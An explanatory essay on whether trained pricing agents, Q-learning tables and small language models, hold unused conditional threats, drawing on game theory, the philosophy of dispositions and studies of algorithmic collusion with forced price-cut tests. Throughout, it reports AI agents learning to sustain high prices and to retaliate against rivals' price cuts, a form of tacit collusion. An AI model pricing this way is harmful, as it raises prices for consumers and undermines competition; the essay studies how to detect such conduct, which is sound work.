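# When a learned cooperative policy can be said to hold a conditional threat

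## Cooperation, unused punishments and the question of what a policy holds

A conditional threat is a disposition to punish a partner if the partner stops cooperating. People and governments usually announce their threats, but two computer programs that learn a game by trial and error may settle into cooperating indefinitely without announcing anything, and observers then disagree about whether the cooperation is backed by a readiness to retaliate. Economists and competition lawyers, who take their account of threats from game theory, have debated this for several years in the case of pricing software that learns to keep prices high. The philosophical literature on how a thing can have a readiness that it never shows is older, and it discusses properties such as fragility.

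Suppose two agents meet repeatedly and cooperate every time. The first agent's past moves alone do not determine whether it threatens the second, because an agent that never retaliates could have made the same moves.

### Repeated games and the parts of a policy that play never reaches

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3; if both defect, each earns 1; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so two self-interested players earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

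In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to earlier rounds. Defection in one round may lead to defection in later ones, so the best choice is no longer obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists arms spending by military rivals and price setting by two dominant firms as situations that the repeated game fits better than a single round.

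A policy is the rule, fixed by training, that maps what an agent observes to its next action or to probabilities over actions. Game theorists use the word "strategy" for a complete plan that specifies a player's move at every point the game could reach. Two players' strategies together determine one path through those points. Situations on that path are on-path, and situations that would arise only if a player departed from their strategy are off-path. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, very different strategies can therefore produce identical play. Against a partner that always defects, a strategy of constant defection looks the same as one that would switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated at, say, the fifteenth opportunity, because that condition is never met.

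A trigger strategy uses such a clause. It prescribes cooperation until someone deviates from the established cooperative play, and then a punishment, which is a response that lowers the deviator's later payoff. If the strategy succeeds, nobody deviates and the punishment is never used.

### Four policies and one record

A policy that remembers only the previous round can be written out in full. It needs an opening move, which is cooperation in every example here, and a move for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the four policies below, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

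| Policy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent itself defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so one defection by either side ends cooperation for good. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates whenever the two agents made the same move in the last round.

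When any two of these policies play each other, or any one plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in the first round. Their next move then comes from the first column, where every policy has a C, so they cooperate again, and the same happens in every later round. All ten pairings therefore produce the same record, and observing more rounds will not tell them apart, because the players never use the other three columns.

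A single defection by the partner would at least partly distinguish the four strategies. Always cooperate would keep cooperating, while the other three would defect in the next round. Those three differ in when they resume cooperating. Tit-for-tat does so once the partner cooperates. Win-stay, lose-shift does so only after a round in which both players defect, and grim never does.

### When the punishment is large enough

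Whether a punishment outweighs the gain from deviating depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff that arrives *n* rounds from now counts for δⁿ times its face value. δ can stand for impatience or for the probability that the game continues after each round, with little mathematical difference. If it is the probability of continuing, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ is 0.5 and twenty when δ is 0.95. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives this formula for two firms that bid high or low for the payoffs used here.

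Against grim, an agent that cooperates for ever earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects from now on earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 4δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. No other deviation does better, because grim defects for ever after the first defection, whatever its partner does. The partner's best reply is to defect as well and take 1 a round instead of 0.

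Win-stay, lose-shift also responds to a first defection with a defection. But if the partner keeps defecting, both defect in the second round, so the policy returns to cooperation in the third and the partner can exploit it again. The persistent defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. Over each pair of rounds that is 5 + δ, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating, and the first sum is larger for every δ below 1. With these payoffs, then, win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection but never makes it unprofitable. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, the same policy table makes persistent defection unprofitable for any δ above 1/2. Whether a policy's response makes deviating unprofitable therefore depends on the payoffs and on how much the partner cares about later rounds, as well as on the policy's table.

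### Why an off-path output is not yet a threat

Every policy specifies an action after a defection, so finding one doesn't show that the policy holds a threat. A lookup table has an entry in each cell, and a neural network returns an action for inputs unlike any in its training. Even a policy of always cooperating has an off-path output, which is C. To count as a threat, the output must at least be one that would hurt the deviator.

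Even that may not be enough. Eight tables of this size have a C in the first column, and in four of them the entry for a partner's defection is D. Filling in the three off-path cells by coin toss would therefore produce a "retaliating" policy half the time. Views differ on whether such an accident amounts to a threat, and the question matters in practice because training may leave off-path entries close to accidental.

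Discussions of threats also tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the policy would punish a deviation. The second is that this punishment would make deviating unprofitable. Win-stay, lose-shift satisfies the first claim but not the second. The third, which is the only claim of deterrence, is that the partner cooperates because it would otherwise be punished.

The claim of deterrence can be false even when the other two claims are true. If grim is paired with always cooperate and δ is 0.95, grim would respond to a defection, and permanent defection would earn the partner 24 instead of 60. But the partner's table has a C in every cell, so the partner would behave the same way if grim were replaced by a second copy of always cooperate. Grim's readiness to punish therefore explains none of the partner's conduct. However, if the partner acquired its table by training against grim, punishments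 during training may be why the Cs are there. A claim about deterrence therefore needs to specify whether it concerns how the partner came to cooperate or what keeps it cooperating now.

### Readiness without display

Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition, meaning a property of responding in a certain way (the manifestation) under certain conditions (the stimulus). A fragile glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if it stands in a cupboard for a century and never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) concludes that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. It adds that this makes dispositions puzzling, since two objects can then differ only in what they would do.

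A conditional threat fits this pattern, with a deviation as the stimulus and a punishment as the manifestation. An agent could have the disposition without ever meeting a deviation. Either part can be vague. Striking a glass is a stimulus for fragility, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking it is, or whether a glass that splinters has shattered. Philosophers often deal with this by replacing the everyday word with a phrase that names the stimulus and the manifestation, such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". Being this specific also helps with threats. Tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay, lose-shift are all disposed to defect in the round after a partner's first defection, but only grim is disposed to go on defecting whatever the partner does next.

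One could call a trained policy a threat because of how the agent behaves, what it would do if its partner deviated, or what inside it would produce that response. Each of these requires different evidence. The agent's behavior can be observed directly. Finding out what it would do requires a forced-deviation test, which overrides the partner's action and records the agent's reply. This test can mislead if something creates, removes or blocks the disposition just as the stimulus arrives (philosophers speak of finks and masks). Identifying the internal basis requires examining the policy itself and the training that shaped it.

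### The pricing game

Most of the evidence about trained agents comes from one repeated game, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the standard test bed. Two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers drift smoothly towards the cheaper firm, and some buy from neither: at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells

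*q*₁ = exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. There are two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, about 1.473, neither firm could raise its profit for the period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the two firms' joint profit. Researchers report results on a price index that puts the Nash price at 0 and the monopoly price at 1.

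The game is a form of prisoner's dilemma. Under the demand formula, each firm earns 0.337 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the Nash price. If one firm charges the monopoly price and the other undercuts it by charging 1.66, the undercutting firm earns 0.412 and its rival earns 0.200. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a counterpart to Grim, a rule that charges the collusive price if both firms charged it in the previous period and the competitive price otherwise. With these profits, the earlier calculation gives a threshold for δ of about 0.4, which agrees with the figure that Calvano and colleagues report for their game. They set δ at 0.95, well above the threshold, so punishment can sustain high prices.

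Each agent chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and observes only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states, and a policy is a table with 225 entries where the policies above had four. The agents fill it by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). For every state *s* and price *a* the agent stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the discounted profit to come. After charging a price, earning profit π and arriving in a new state *s*′, it revises that one estimate:

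new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiments, and the maximum runs over the prices *a*′ available in the new state. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and it picks at random less and less often as training goes on. When learning stops, the policy assigns to each state the price with the highest estimate there.

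Studies disagree about how much training the off-path entries receive. Calvano and colleagues calculate that in their main experiment random exploration alone updates each estimate about 20 times on average, which reduces the arbitrary starting value's weight to roughly 3 per cent. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which rebuilt the game with a somewhat different training schedule, reports that off-path estimates keep their starting values or reflect a handful of samples. Even 20 updates are weaker support than they sound, because random choices are most frequent early in training, when the rival is also choosing at random and has no settled behaviour to learn from.

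Trained agents in this game regularly arrive at prices well above the Nash price, but economists do not count high prices alone as collusion. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) gives the example of firms that lobby a government to impose a price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without any firm enforcing them on another. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high-price outcome and punish it for departing from it. Under this definition, a firm's price today must affect its rivals' prices tomorrow. Calvano and colleagues adopt the definition and add a case from earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, whose learning algorithms restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory of past actions and cared only about current profit. Such algorithms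 cannot be sustaining high prices by threats. More likely, they had failed to learn what was profitable.

Two trained pairs can have the same price and profit even though only one of them would punish a price cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to play the pricing game, some against a rival that copied the agent's last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In the clearest comparison, both pairs had a price index just under 1.2 and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. When one agent in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, the pairs responded differently. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other agent did not react and the cut was profitable. In the pair trained against the undercutter, the other agent matched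 the cut in full and the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutter produced a pair that enforced its high price in this way.

In the pricing game, much as in the four small tables, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents, then froze the policies by switching learning off, so that the tests could not change them. When they forced one agent to undercut for a single period, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. The cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent; in the remaining 78, any response was too mild to cancel the gain. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports punishment too weak to deter the deviation under test, in about a fifth of its simulations where deviating was profitable. The one-period test makes the Q-learning pairs look like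 agents with an effective threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable course of action against each frozen partner, allowing for the partner's reactions, and found that it would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The agents do not take that course, and on this account the reason is that they never try it.

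## The behavioural view: attribute only what conduct shows

On the behavioural view, an observer may say that a policy holds a threat only if its conduct shows one, as when it has punished a defection. The observer cannot yet say this of a policy that has only ever cooperated, whatever it would do in situations it has never reached.

One good reason for this restraint is that a competition authority can collect prices far more easily than it can inspect the software that set them. Another is that off-path outputs are weak evidence by themselves. Many may be accidental, so anyone who counts every hostile one as a threat will find threats almost everywhere.

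The way these agents learn also supports the behavioural view. A Q-learning agent learns only from the prices it has seen and the profits that followed. A punishment that its partner never carried out did not affect those profits, so it cannot have taught the agent to cooperate. If a threat explains how two such agents came to cooperate, at least one of them must have carried it out at some point, if only during training. The argument is weaker for an agent that can work out what its partner would do, as a person can.

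### Solubility without water

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a language for science out of observable terms, met the same difficulty with words such as "soluble". Suppose a thing is defined as soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. Carnap worked with the material conditional, the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. A stone that nobody ever puts in water would then be soluble. A parallel definition of a threat would fail in the same way, because a policy of always cooperating would satisfy it as long as no partner defected.

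Carnap's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was a reduction sentence, which moves the test condition to the front:

If someone puts *x* into water, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves.

The sentence tells us whether a lump of sugar in a glass of water is soluble. But it is true of a stone on a shelf whether or not we call the stone soluble, so it doesn't tell us whether the stone is soluble. It therefore cannot replace the word "soluble" in all its uses. Carnap accepted this, but many other philosophers considered it a serious problem.

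The counterpart for a policy would be:

If the partner defects, then the policy holds a threat if and only if it punishes the defection.

This sentence gives a clear answer for each of the four small policies, but only after a partner has defected.

A behaviourist stricter than Carnap could deny that a policy holds a threat until it has punished someone. But then a frozen policy would acquire a threat at its partner's first defection, although nothing in the policy had changed. The stricter rule would also miss every threat that deters so well it is never carried out. Carnap's version avoids both results, but it leaves undetermined whether a policy holds a threat under stable cooperation, which is the case in dispute.

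### The deflationary position

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a different reason for caution. It calls a strategy, meaning a rule that maps past prices to the next price, "a human interpretation of the dynamics" that an algorithm generates. The interpretation fits a Q-learning agent with a one-period memory, whose table is such a rule. Exp3, another standard learning algorithm, keeps a running estimate of what each price has earned and picks the better earners more often. The interpretation does not fit Exp3, which has no entry for "after a defection" that an observer could look up. The paper also objects to calling algorithmic collusion autonomous, arguing that algorithms "are simply doing what they are programmed to do".

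They would rather judge a pricing algorithm by the discounted profit it earns for its owner, including against rivals that use a different algorithm. By that standard Q-learning can do badly. On a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit, and with a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents score 0.49 each, about what two firms would score by picking prices at random from the same list. If one firm switches to Exp3, it scores 0.62 and the remaining Q-learning agent drops to 0.26. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods contribute less than 0.1 per cent of the total, whereas Calvano and colleagues' agents took at least 400,000 periods to settle. The firm therefore earns almost all its discounted profit before the agents reach their final policy and any punishments it contains.

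This gives the behavioural view less support than it first seems. A program written to play grim also does only what it is programmed to do, and it still punishes defections. In Q-learning, moreover, the code fixes how the agent learns but not which policy results. Den Boer and colleagues ran a version of the pricing game with only two prices 1,000 times. The same code produced a pair playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41 per cent of runs, always defect in 3.6 per cent and grim in 2.4 per cent. In the remaining 53 per cent or so, at least one policy was not a best response to the other. To sort the runs this way, they had to read the off-path entries, and they describe a D after the partner's defection as a punishment. Their scepticism therefore concerns what observers may infer from such a table, and it is compatible with saying that a particular policy would punish.

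The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* is more guarded. It grants that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, though only on timescales that don't matter to the firm, and it leaves open whether autonomous collusion will become a danger to competition.

### Prices, profits and correlations

How much the behavioural view can attribute depends on what counts as conduct. The narrowest definition covers only outcomes, meaning prices and profits. Den Boer and colleagues point out that two firms that always charge the monopoly price get the top score on the usual profit measure, although neither would punish the other for anything. In their two-price runs, both firms ended up charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 43 per cent of runs reached an equilibrium that included punishment.

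Observers can learn more by watching the same agent under different conditions. Tran and Yu trained language models to trade in a simulated market, where two traders who know an asset's value can both earn more by placing smaller orders than they would under competition. One model, trained against copies of itself, earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. But it placed the same orders when it traded alone. It had learned to order exactly the value that appeared in its prompt, so habit was a more likely explanation than collusion. The model might still have reacted to a rival's deviation, so Tran and Yu also forced deviations, and found no reaction.

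Another option is to look for a link between an agent's price and its rival's last price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used this method in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Tran and Yu partly reproduce. In its simplest form, the observer fits the equation

*p*₁(*t*) = *a* + *b* *p*₂(*t* − 1) + error

to the prices from ordinary play. The estimate of *b* is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the rival's last price. If *b* is positive, firm 1 tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, which could be a sign of punishment.

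A positive coefficient could also be a sign of ordinary competition. In the pricing game, a firm that cares only about its current profit responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price 29 to 44 per cent as much, because its most profitable price falls when the rival's does. Tran and Yu tested this by telling a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to maximise its profit in the current period only. The coefficient was still positive, at 0.21, although this agent had no reason to punish anyone. The method also fails if the rival always charges the same price, because the covariance and the variance are then both zero and *b* is undefined.

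### Two trained pairs with the same conduct

Tran and Yu's trained pricing agents are the hardest case for the behavioural view. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In each period, a prompt described the market and listed the last eight periods, and the model replied with a price. Before training, its prices did not respond to its rival's and were so high that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

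The training method, group relative policy optimisation, runs several sessions side by side and compares them. Here each group had eight sessions of 16 periods. Each price received credit for profit in its own period and later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. Updates raised the probability of prices that had done better than the group's average. Because the credit included later profits, an agent could learn from how its rival responded.

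Some agents trained against the copying rival, which played tit-for-tat with prices and opened at the monopoly price. An agent that undercut this rival won customers for one period, and the rival matched the cut in the next. The agents learned to stay near the monopoly price, with a price index of 1.01 in training. They never had to respond to a cut, because this rival never cut first.

The others trained against the undercutting rival, which Tran and Yu call the cheater. It charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it had a 50 per cent chance each period of cutting its price by 10 to 25 per cent. It stopped cheating only if the agent started a price war, by responding with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price, and then only for the next ten periods. A war cost the agent 27 per cent of one period's competitive profit, but over a whole session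 this response would have earned it about 5 per cent more than matching the cuts. In each of nine training runs, the agents started a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. They learned instead to copy the rival's last price. This paid immediately, because the cheater went back to the monopoly price after a cut whatever the agent did, but it did not stop the cheating.

Each pair of copies then played 40 sessions of 100 periods. In the first pair trained against tit-for-tat, all 8,000 prices were exactly 2, twice the cost of a unit. The first pair trained against the cheater charged 2 in nearly every period, and six of the other eight runs against the cheater also settled at that price. Under the demand formula, two firms that both charge 2 each sell a third of a unit and earn 0.333, about 1.5 times the Nash profit. In these sessions, the first pair trained against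 tit-for-tat earned 1.50 times the Nash profit, and the first pair trained against the cheater earned 1.49 times.

Prices vary too little for the regression to fit anything. Only the pair trained against the cheater responds to a forced price cut, but an observer limited to ordinary play would have no grounds for calling one policy a threat and not the other.

The agreement between the two pairs is not quite perfect. In one of the 40 sessions of the pair trained against the cheater, one firm priced at cost in period 99 without provocation, and the other priced at cost in period 100, the last of the session. That session therefore contains some evidence of a response. If observers judged each session separately, they would reach different verdicts on the same frozen policy because of one stray price.

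The pairs also behave differently when every amount of money is ten times as large. The pair trained against tit-for-tat still charges twice its cost, while the first pair trained against the cheater falls to a price index of 0.83, and some of the others fall far below the Nash price. An observer could therefore distinguish the pairs without forcing a price cut, but might well draw the wrong conclusion, because the pair that keeps its high price more steadily is the one that does not enforce it.

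### The record of training

A defender of the behavioural view could count the agents' behaviour during training as part of their conduct. This would distinguish the two pairs, because only the agents trained against the cheater ever responded to a rival's cuts. The agents trained against tit-for-tat had been punished for their own cuts but had never had an occasion to punish.

However, a policy changes throughout training, so its record covers many successive policies. The untrained model responded to 99.6 per cent of the cheater's cuts with a price above the cheater's, and matching became common only later. The cuts also started from the monopoly price, whereas the copies later settled slightly above it. All nine runs against the cheater involved the same kind of experience, yet fewer than half produced a pair that enforced its high price. An agent's past responses to cuts are good evidence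 that it will respond to the next one, but using them as evidence about the finished policy means assuming that it would still respond that way in circumstances slightly different from those of training.

### Written threats

Language models also produce text, and a written plan to retaliate might seem to be the best evidence of a threat after retaliation itself. Fish and colleagues used their agents' writing as well as price correlations, and also reset agents with implanted plans. Tran and Yu compared what untrained, prompted agents wrote with how those agents responded to forced price cuts. They used a language model to classify the text and checked its labels against those of two stronger models and, for 100 items, two people.

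GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Models with publicly available weights did so in up to 16 per cent. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched a forced 10 per cent price cut in full, while a firm maximising its current profit would have followed only 37 per cent of the way. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so its readiness to retaliate did not reliably produce cooperation. In the trading market, Tran and Yu let pairs of another model, Qwen3-8B, exchange one message per period. Most messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and neither trader responded when the other deviated.

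The pricing agents wrote notes for their own use. Their rivals never read them, so the notes could not deter those rivals and are at most evidence of what their writers would do. That evidence is unreliable, since most of the models that wrote about price wars never engaged in one. The trained agents that did enforce their high price kept no notes. A behaviourist who counts both writing and pricing as conduct will often find that the two conflict. Tran and Yu judge an agent by its pricing and treat what it writes as a hypothesis to test.

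### Forced defections as conduct

A behaviourist does not have to wait for a partner to defect. A forced-deviation test can reveal how a policy would respond, just as putting sugar in water shows whether it is soluble, and the price set in response is as observable as any other. Such a test resolves the hardest case, because a forced price cut distinguishes Tran and Yu's two pairs.

It is unclear what the result shows about an agent that has not been through the test. Tran and Yu force the cut in a copy of the running market, while the original continues undisturbed. If the copied agent punishes the cut, Carnap's sentence applies to the copy but leaves the question open for the original. Extending the result to the original means claiming that it would have done the same, which is a claim about something that did not happen. The claim is plausible because both agents run the same frozen policy,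 but that reason relies on what the agents share internally, not on their conduct.

The same problem arises for the past. Suppose two agents cooperate for a thousand periods, then an experimenter forces a cut and one of the agents punishes it. If that agent's threat began with the test, the result has no bearing on the earlier periods. If the agent held the threat all along, its conduct in those periods did not show it.

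One forced cut is also a narrow test. Den Boer and colleagues want tests of permanent price cuts and price rises as well as one-period cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect a punishment to respond to departures from an established path, depend on the opponent it is meant to discipline, and make deviating unprofitable. To check all this, an experimenter has to compare what the same policy would do from the same starting point in several situations, only one of which can occur in a single course of play.

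Philosophers of dispositions made a similar change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they came to accept that Carnap's kind of logic could not analyse words such as "soluble", and they turned to sentences about what a thing would do if it were put in water. A behaviourist who relies on forced tests to judge untested agents has made the same move. Such a behaviourist can still insist that any difference between a policy that holds a threat and one that doesn't must show up in some possible test, but can no longer require a policy to punish someone before it counts as holding a threat.

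## The counterfactual view: the policy would punish if its partner deviated

On the counterfactual view, a policy holds a threat if it would punish its partner for deviating, even if the partner never deviates. Grim therefore holds its threat throughout a long run of cooperation, and a defection only reveals it. Always cooperate never holds a threat, although its record may be identical to Grim's.

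### The simple conditional analysis

The view applies to policies an account of dispositions that goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. Their successors call it the simple conditional analysis:

A thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if the stimulus occurred.

On this analysis, sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The word "would" avoids Carnap's difficulty with the stone, since it is false that a dry stone would dissolve if someone put it in water.

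Ryle, Quine and Goodman disagreed about how to explain a sentence such as "the sugar would dissolve in water". Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared it to a ticket that permits us to infer the response from the stimulus, and denied that it reports a hidden state of the sugar. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), thought it depends on an internal structure that soluble things share. Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), thought "would" itself needed explaining, and asked what entitles us to extend a word like "soluble" from things that have dissolved to similar things that haven't. For a frozen policy the disagreement matters less in practice, because anyone with a copy can run it with a partner that deviates and see whether it punishes.

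Applied to a policy, the analysis needs a history and a particular deviation:

After a given history, a policy holds a threat against a given deviation if and only if the policy would act so as to lower the partner's later payoff if the partner deviated in that way.

"Lower" here means lower than if the policy had ignored the deviation. If a partner defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again, it earns 0 in the round after its defection. It would have earned 3 if tit-for-tat had ignored the defection, so tit-for-tat meets the condition. Whether a policy holds a threat also depends on the history. Grim holds one after mutual cooperation but not after someone has defected, because from then on it defects whatever the partner does.

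The conditional means only that the policy would punish its partner for deviating. It can be true even if the punishment would not make deviating unprofitable and does not explain why the partner cooperates.

The analysis also counts a D as a threat even if it landed in the right cell by chance. Excluding such accidents requires a further condition on what produces the response. Philosophers have also objected with cases in which something interferes just as the stimulus arrives, making the conditional false of a thing that has the disposition or true of one that lacks it.

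### Forcing a price cut

The main attraction of the view is that it makes an unused threat testable. What a human manager would do about a price cut that never came is partly guesswork, but an experimenter can make the cut happen to a program. As Calvano and colleagues put it, they know what their Q-learning agents "would do in any possible circumstances", because they can read the tables. Their difficulty was in describing 225 entries that differed from one training run to the next. So they asked something narrower, namely whether a price cut pays once the rival has reacted, and tested it as follows:

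1. Train two agents until neither policy has changed for 100,000 periods, and start from the prices they have settled on.
2. For one period, override one agent's choice with the price that would earn it most in that period. The rival chooses at the same moment, so it still charges its usual price.
3. From the next period on, let both agents follow their learned policies again, and record what they charge.
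4. Add up the deviator's discounted profits and compare them with what it would have earned without the cut.

In sessions where both agents settled on the same constant price, that price was most often 1.78. Each firm then earns 0.323 a period under the demand formula. The most profitable cut, to about 1.61, raises the deviator's profit to 0.355. In the following period, the rival charged about 1.54 on average, 13 per cent less than before. Against a rival charging 1.54, the deviator can earn at most 0.252. The rival's response therefore costs the deviator at least 0.071 in one period, more than twice the 0.032 it gained, so the response fits the definition of a punishment.

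Calvano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 trained pairs. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and it typically reduced the deviator's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Most price wars ended after five to seven periods. The deviator took part in the price war, pricing on average only just above its rival when its own policy resumed control. They take this as a sign that the deviator anticipates the punishment, since the rival's last price was still high. This is weaker evidence than the rival's response, because the deviator's entry for that situation could be low for some other reason.

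Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs on the same 15 prices, giving each pair two million periods, and then froze the policies. Freezing keeps the test from changing the policies and lets an experimenter rerun them from any starting point.

The basic result held up. After the forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775, to about the Nash price. In 1,006 pairs, play then returned to the same two prices or the same repeating cycle of prices as before, after an average of 4.7 periods. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and saw the same pattern in all five.

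The conditional holds in the 1,013 pairs where the policy under test punished the price cut. The threat does not require a later return to high prices, since a grim policy would punish and never return to them. In the remaining 11 pairs, the policy did not hold a threat against this particular cut, though some of those pairs may have settled on prices just as high.

### Two copies of one market

A rival's price can fall after a price cut for reasons unrelated to the cut. For example, about 40 per cent of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs settled into a cycle, so their prices changed from period to period even without a deviation. Calvano and colleagues dealt with cycles by starting a deviation at every point of the cycle and averaging the results.

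A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different prices, and a single low price after a cut may be due to chance.

Tran and Yu solved both problems by running two copies of the market. At some point in ordinary play, they duplicate everything, including the agents' histories and any notes the agents have written. In one copy they replace a single agent's price for one period, then let both copies continue. They set the random seeds by session, agent and period, so both copies make the same random draws. The copies should therefore agree until the forced price appears in an agent's prompt, and any later difference is an effect of the deviation.

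They checked the method by running it without a deviation. With models run on their own servers, the two copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. With models reached through OpenAI's service, which doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer, the copies agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent. Neither group showed a response on average, so the mismatches add noise to the results but no visible bias.

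The comparison gives a measure of the response per unit of deviation:

response = (rival's price without the cut − rival's price after the cut) / (deviator's usual price − deviator's forced price).

The numerator uses prices from the two copies in the period after the deviation, and the denominator uses their prices from the period of the deviation. Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and Tran and Yu force one of them down to 1.63 in one copy. If in the next period the rival charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the other, the response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, a full match. If it charges 1.81 in both copies, the response is 0.

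The measure also screens out an agent that draws its prices at random and ignores its rival. In a test on a single market, such an agent would sometimes charge a low price just after its rival cuts its price. With shared seeds, the agent draws the same price in both copies of the market and scores zero.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

A firm that maximizes only its current profit, and expects its rival to repeat its last price, scores 0.29 to 0.44 on this measure, so a response above zero does not by itself show punishment.

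The reason lies in the demand formula. If a firm raises its price slightly, it earns a little more on each of the *q* units it sells, but it loses customers and the margin *p* − 1 that each of them paid. The two effects balance at the price

*p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *q*).

When the rival cuts its price, some of the firm's customers leave, so *q* falls. The right-hand side then falls too, which lowers the firm's most profitable price. When the rival charges 1.81, that price is 1.618, and the firm sells 0.60 units. When the rival charges 1.63, it is 1.541, and the firm sells 0.54 units. The firm therefore lowers its price by 0.077 in response to a cut of 0.18, which is 0.43 times the size of the rival's cut.

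A rival that follows a price cut because doing so maximises its current profit is competing in the ordinary way. Its response still reduces what the deviator earns later, so the conditional, read literally, would count it as a threat. Tran and Yu therefore ask whether the rival cuts its price by more than a firm maximising its current profit would. The conditional then becomes that the policy would respond to a deviation more harshly than its immediate interest requires.

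The baseline is for a firm that maximises its current profit both before and after the cut. An agent that held its price at 1.81 and switched to 1.541 after the cut would score about 1.5, far above the baseline, even though 1.541 is the most profitable price for that period. Tran and Yu's measure rightly counts this as a strong response, because the agent gave up profit while its rival cooperated and stopped doing so when the rival cut its price, much as a trigger strategy would.

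### How the trained agents responded

The table shows how Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents and four versions of Qwen3-0.6B, the small language model they trained to set prices, responded to a price cut. Each language model played against a copy of itself and faced a forced cut of 10 per cent. The Q-learning agents faced the cut that was most profitable in the period when it was made. Gains and losses cover that period and the next eight, in multiples of one period's Nash profit.

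| Agent | Response per unit of cut | Result for the deviator |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.30 | Loses |
| Trained against copies of itself | 0.00 | Loses 0.08 |
| Trained against the copying rival | 0.00 | Gains 0.39 |
| Trained against the cheater, first run | 1.00 | Loses 0.18 |
| The same, but rewarded only for current profit | 0.03 | Loses 0.17 |

The Q-learning agents responded to the deviation with a larger price cut, as expected from Calvano and colleagues' results. The agents trained against the copying rival did not react, and the deviator's cut was profitable in all three training runs. On the counterfactual view, these agents hold no threat against a cut of this size, however steadily they keep their prices high.

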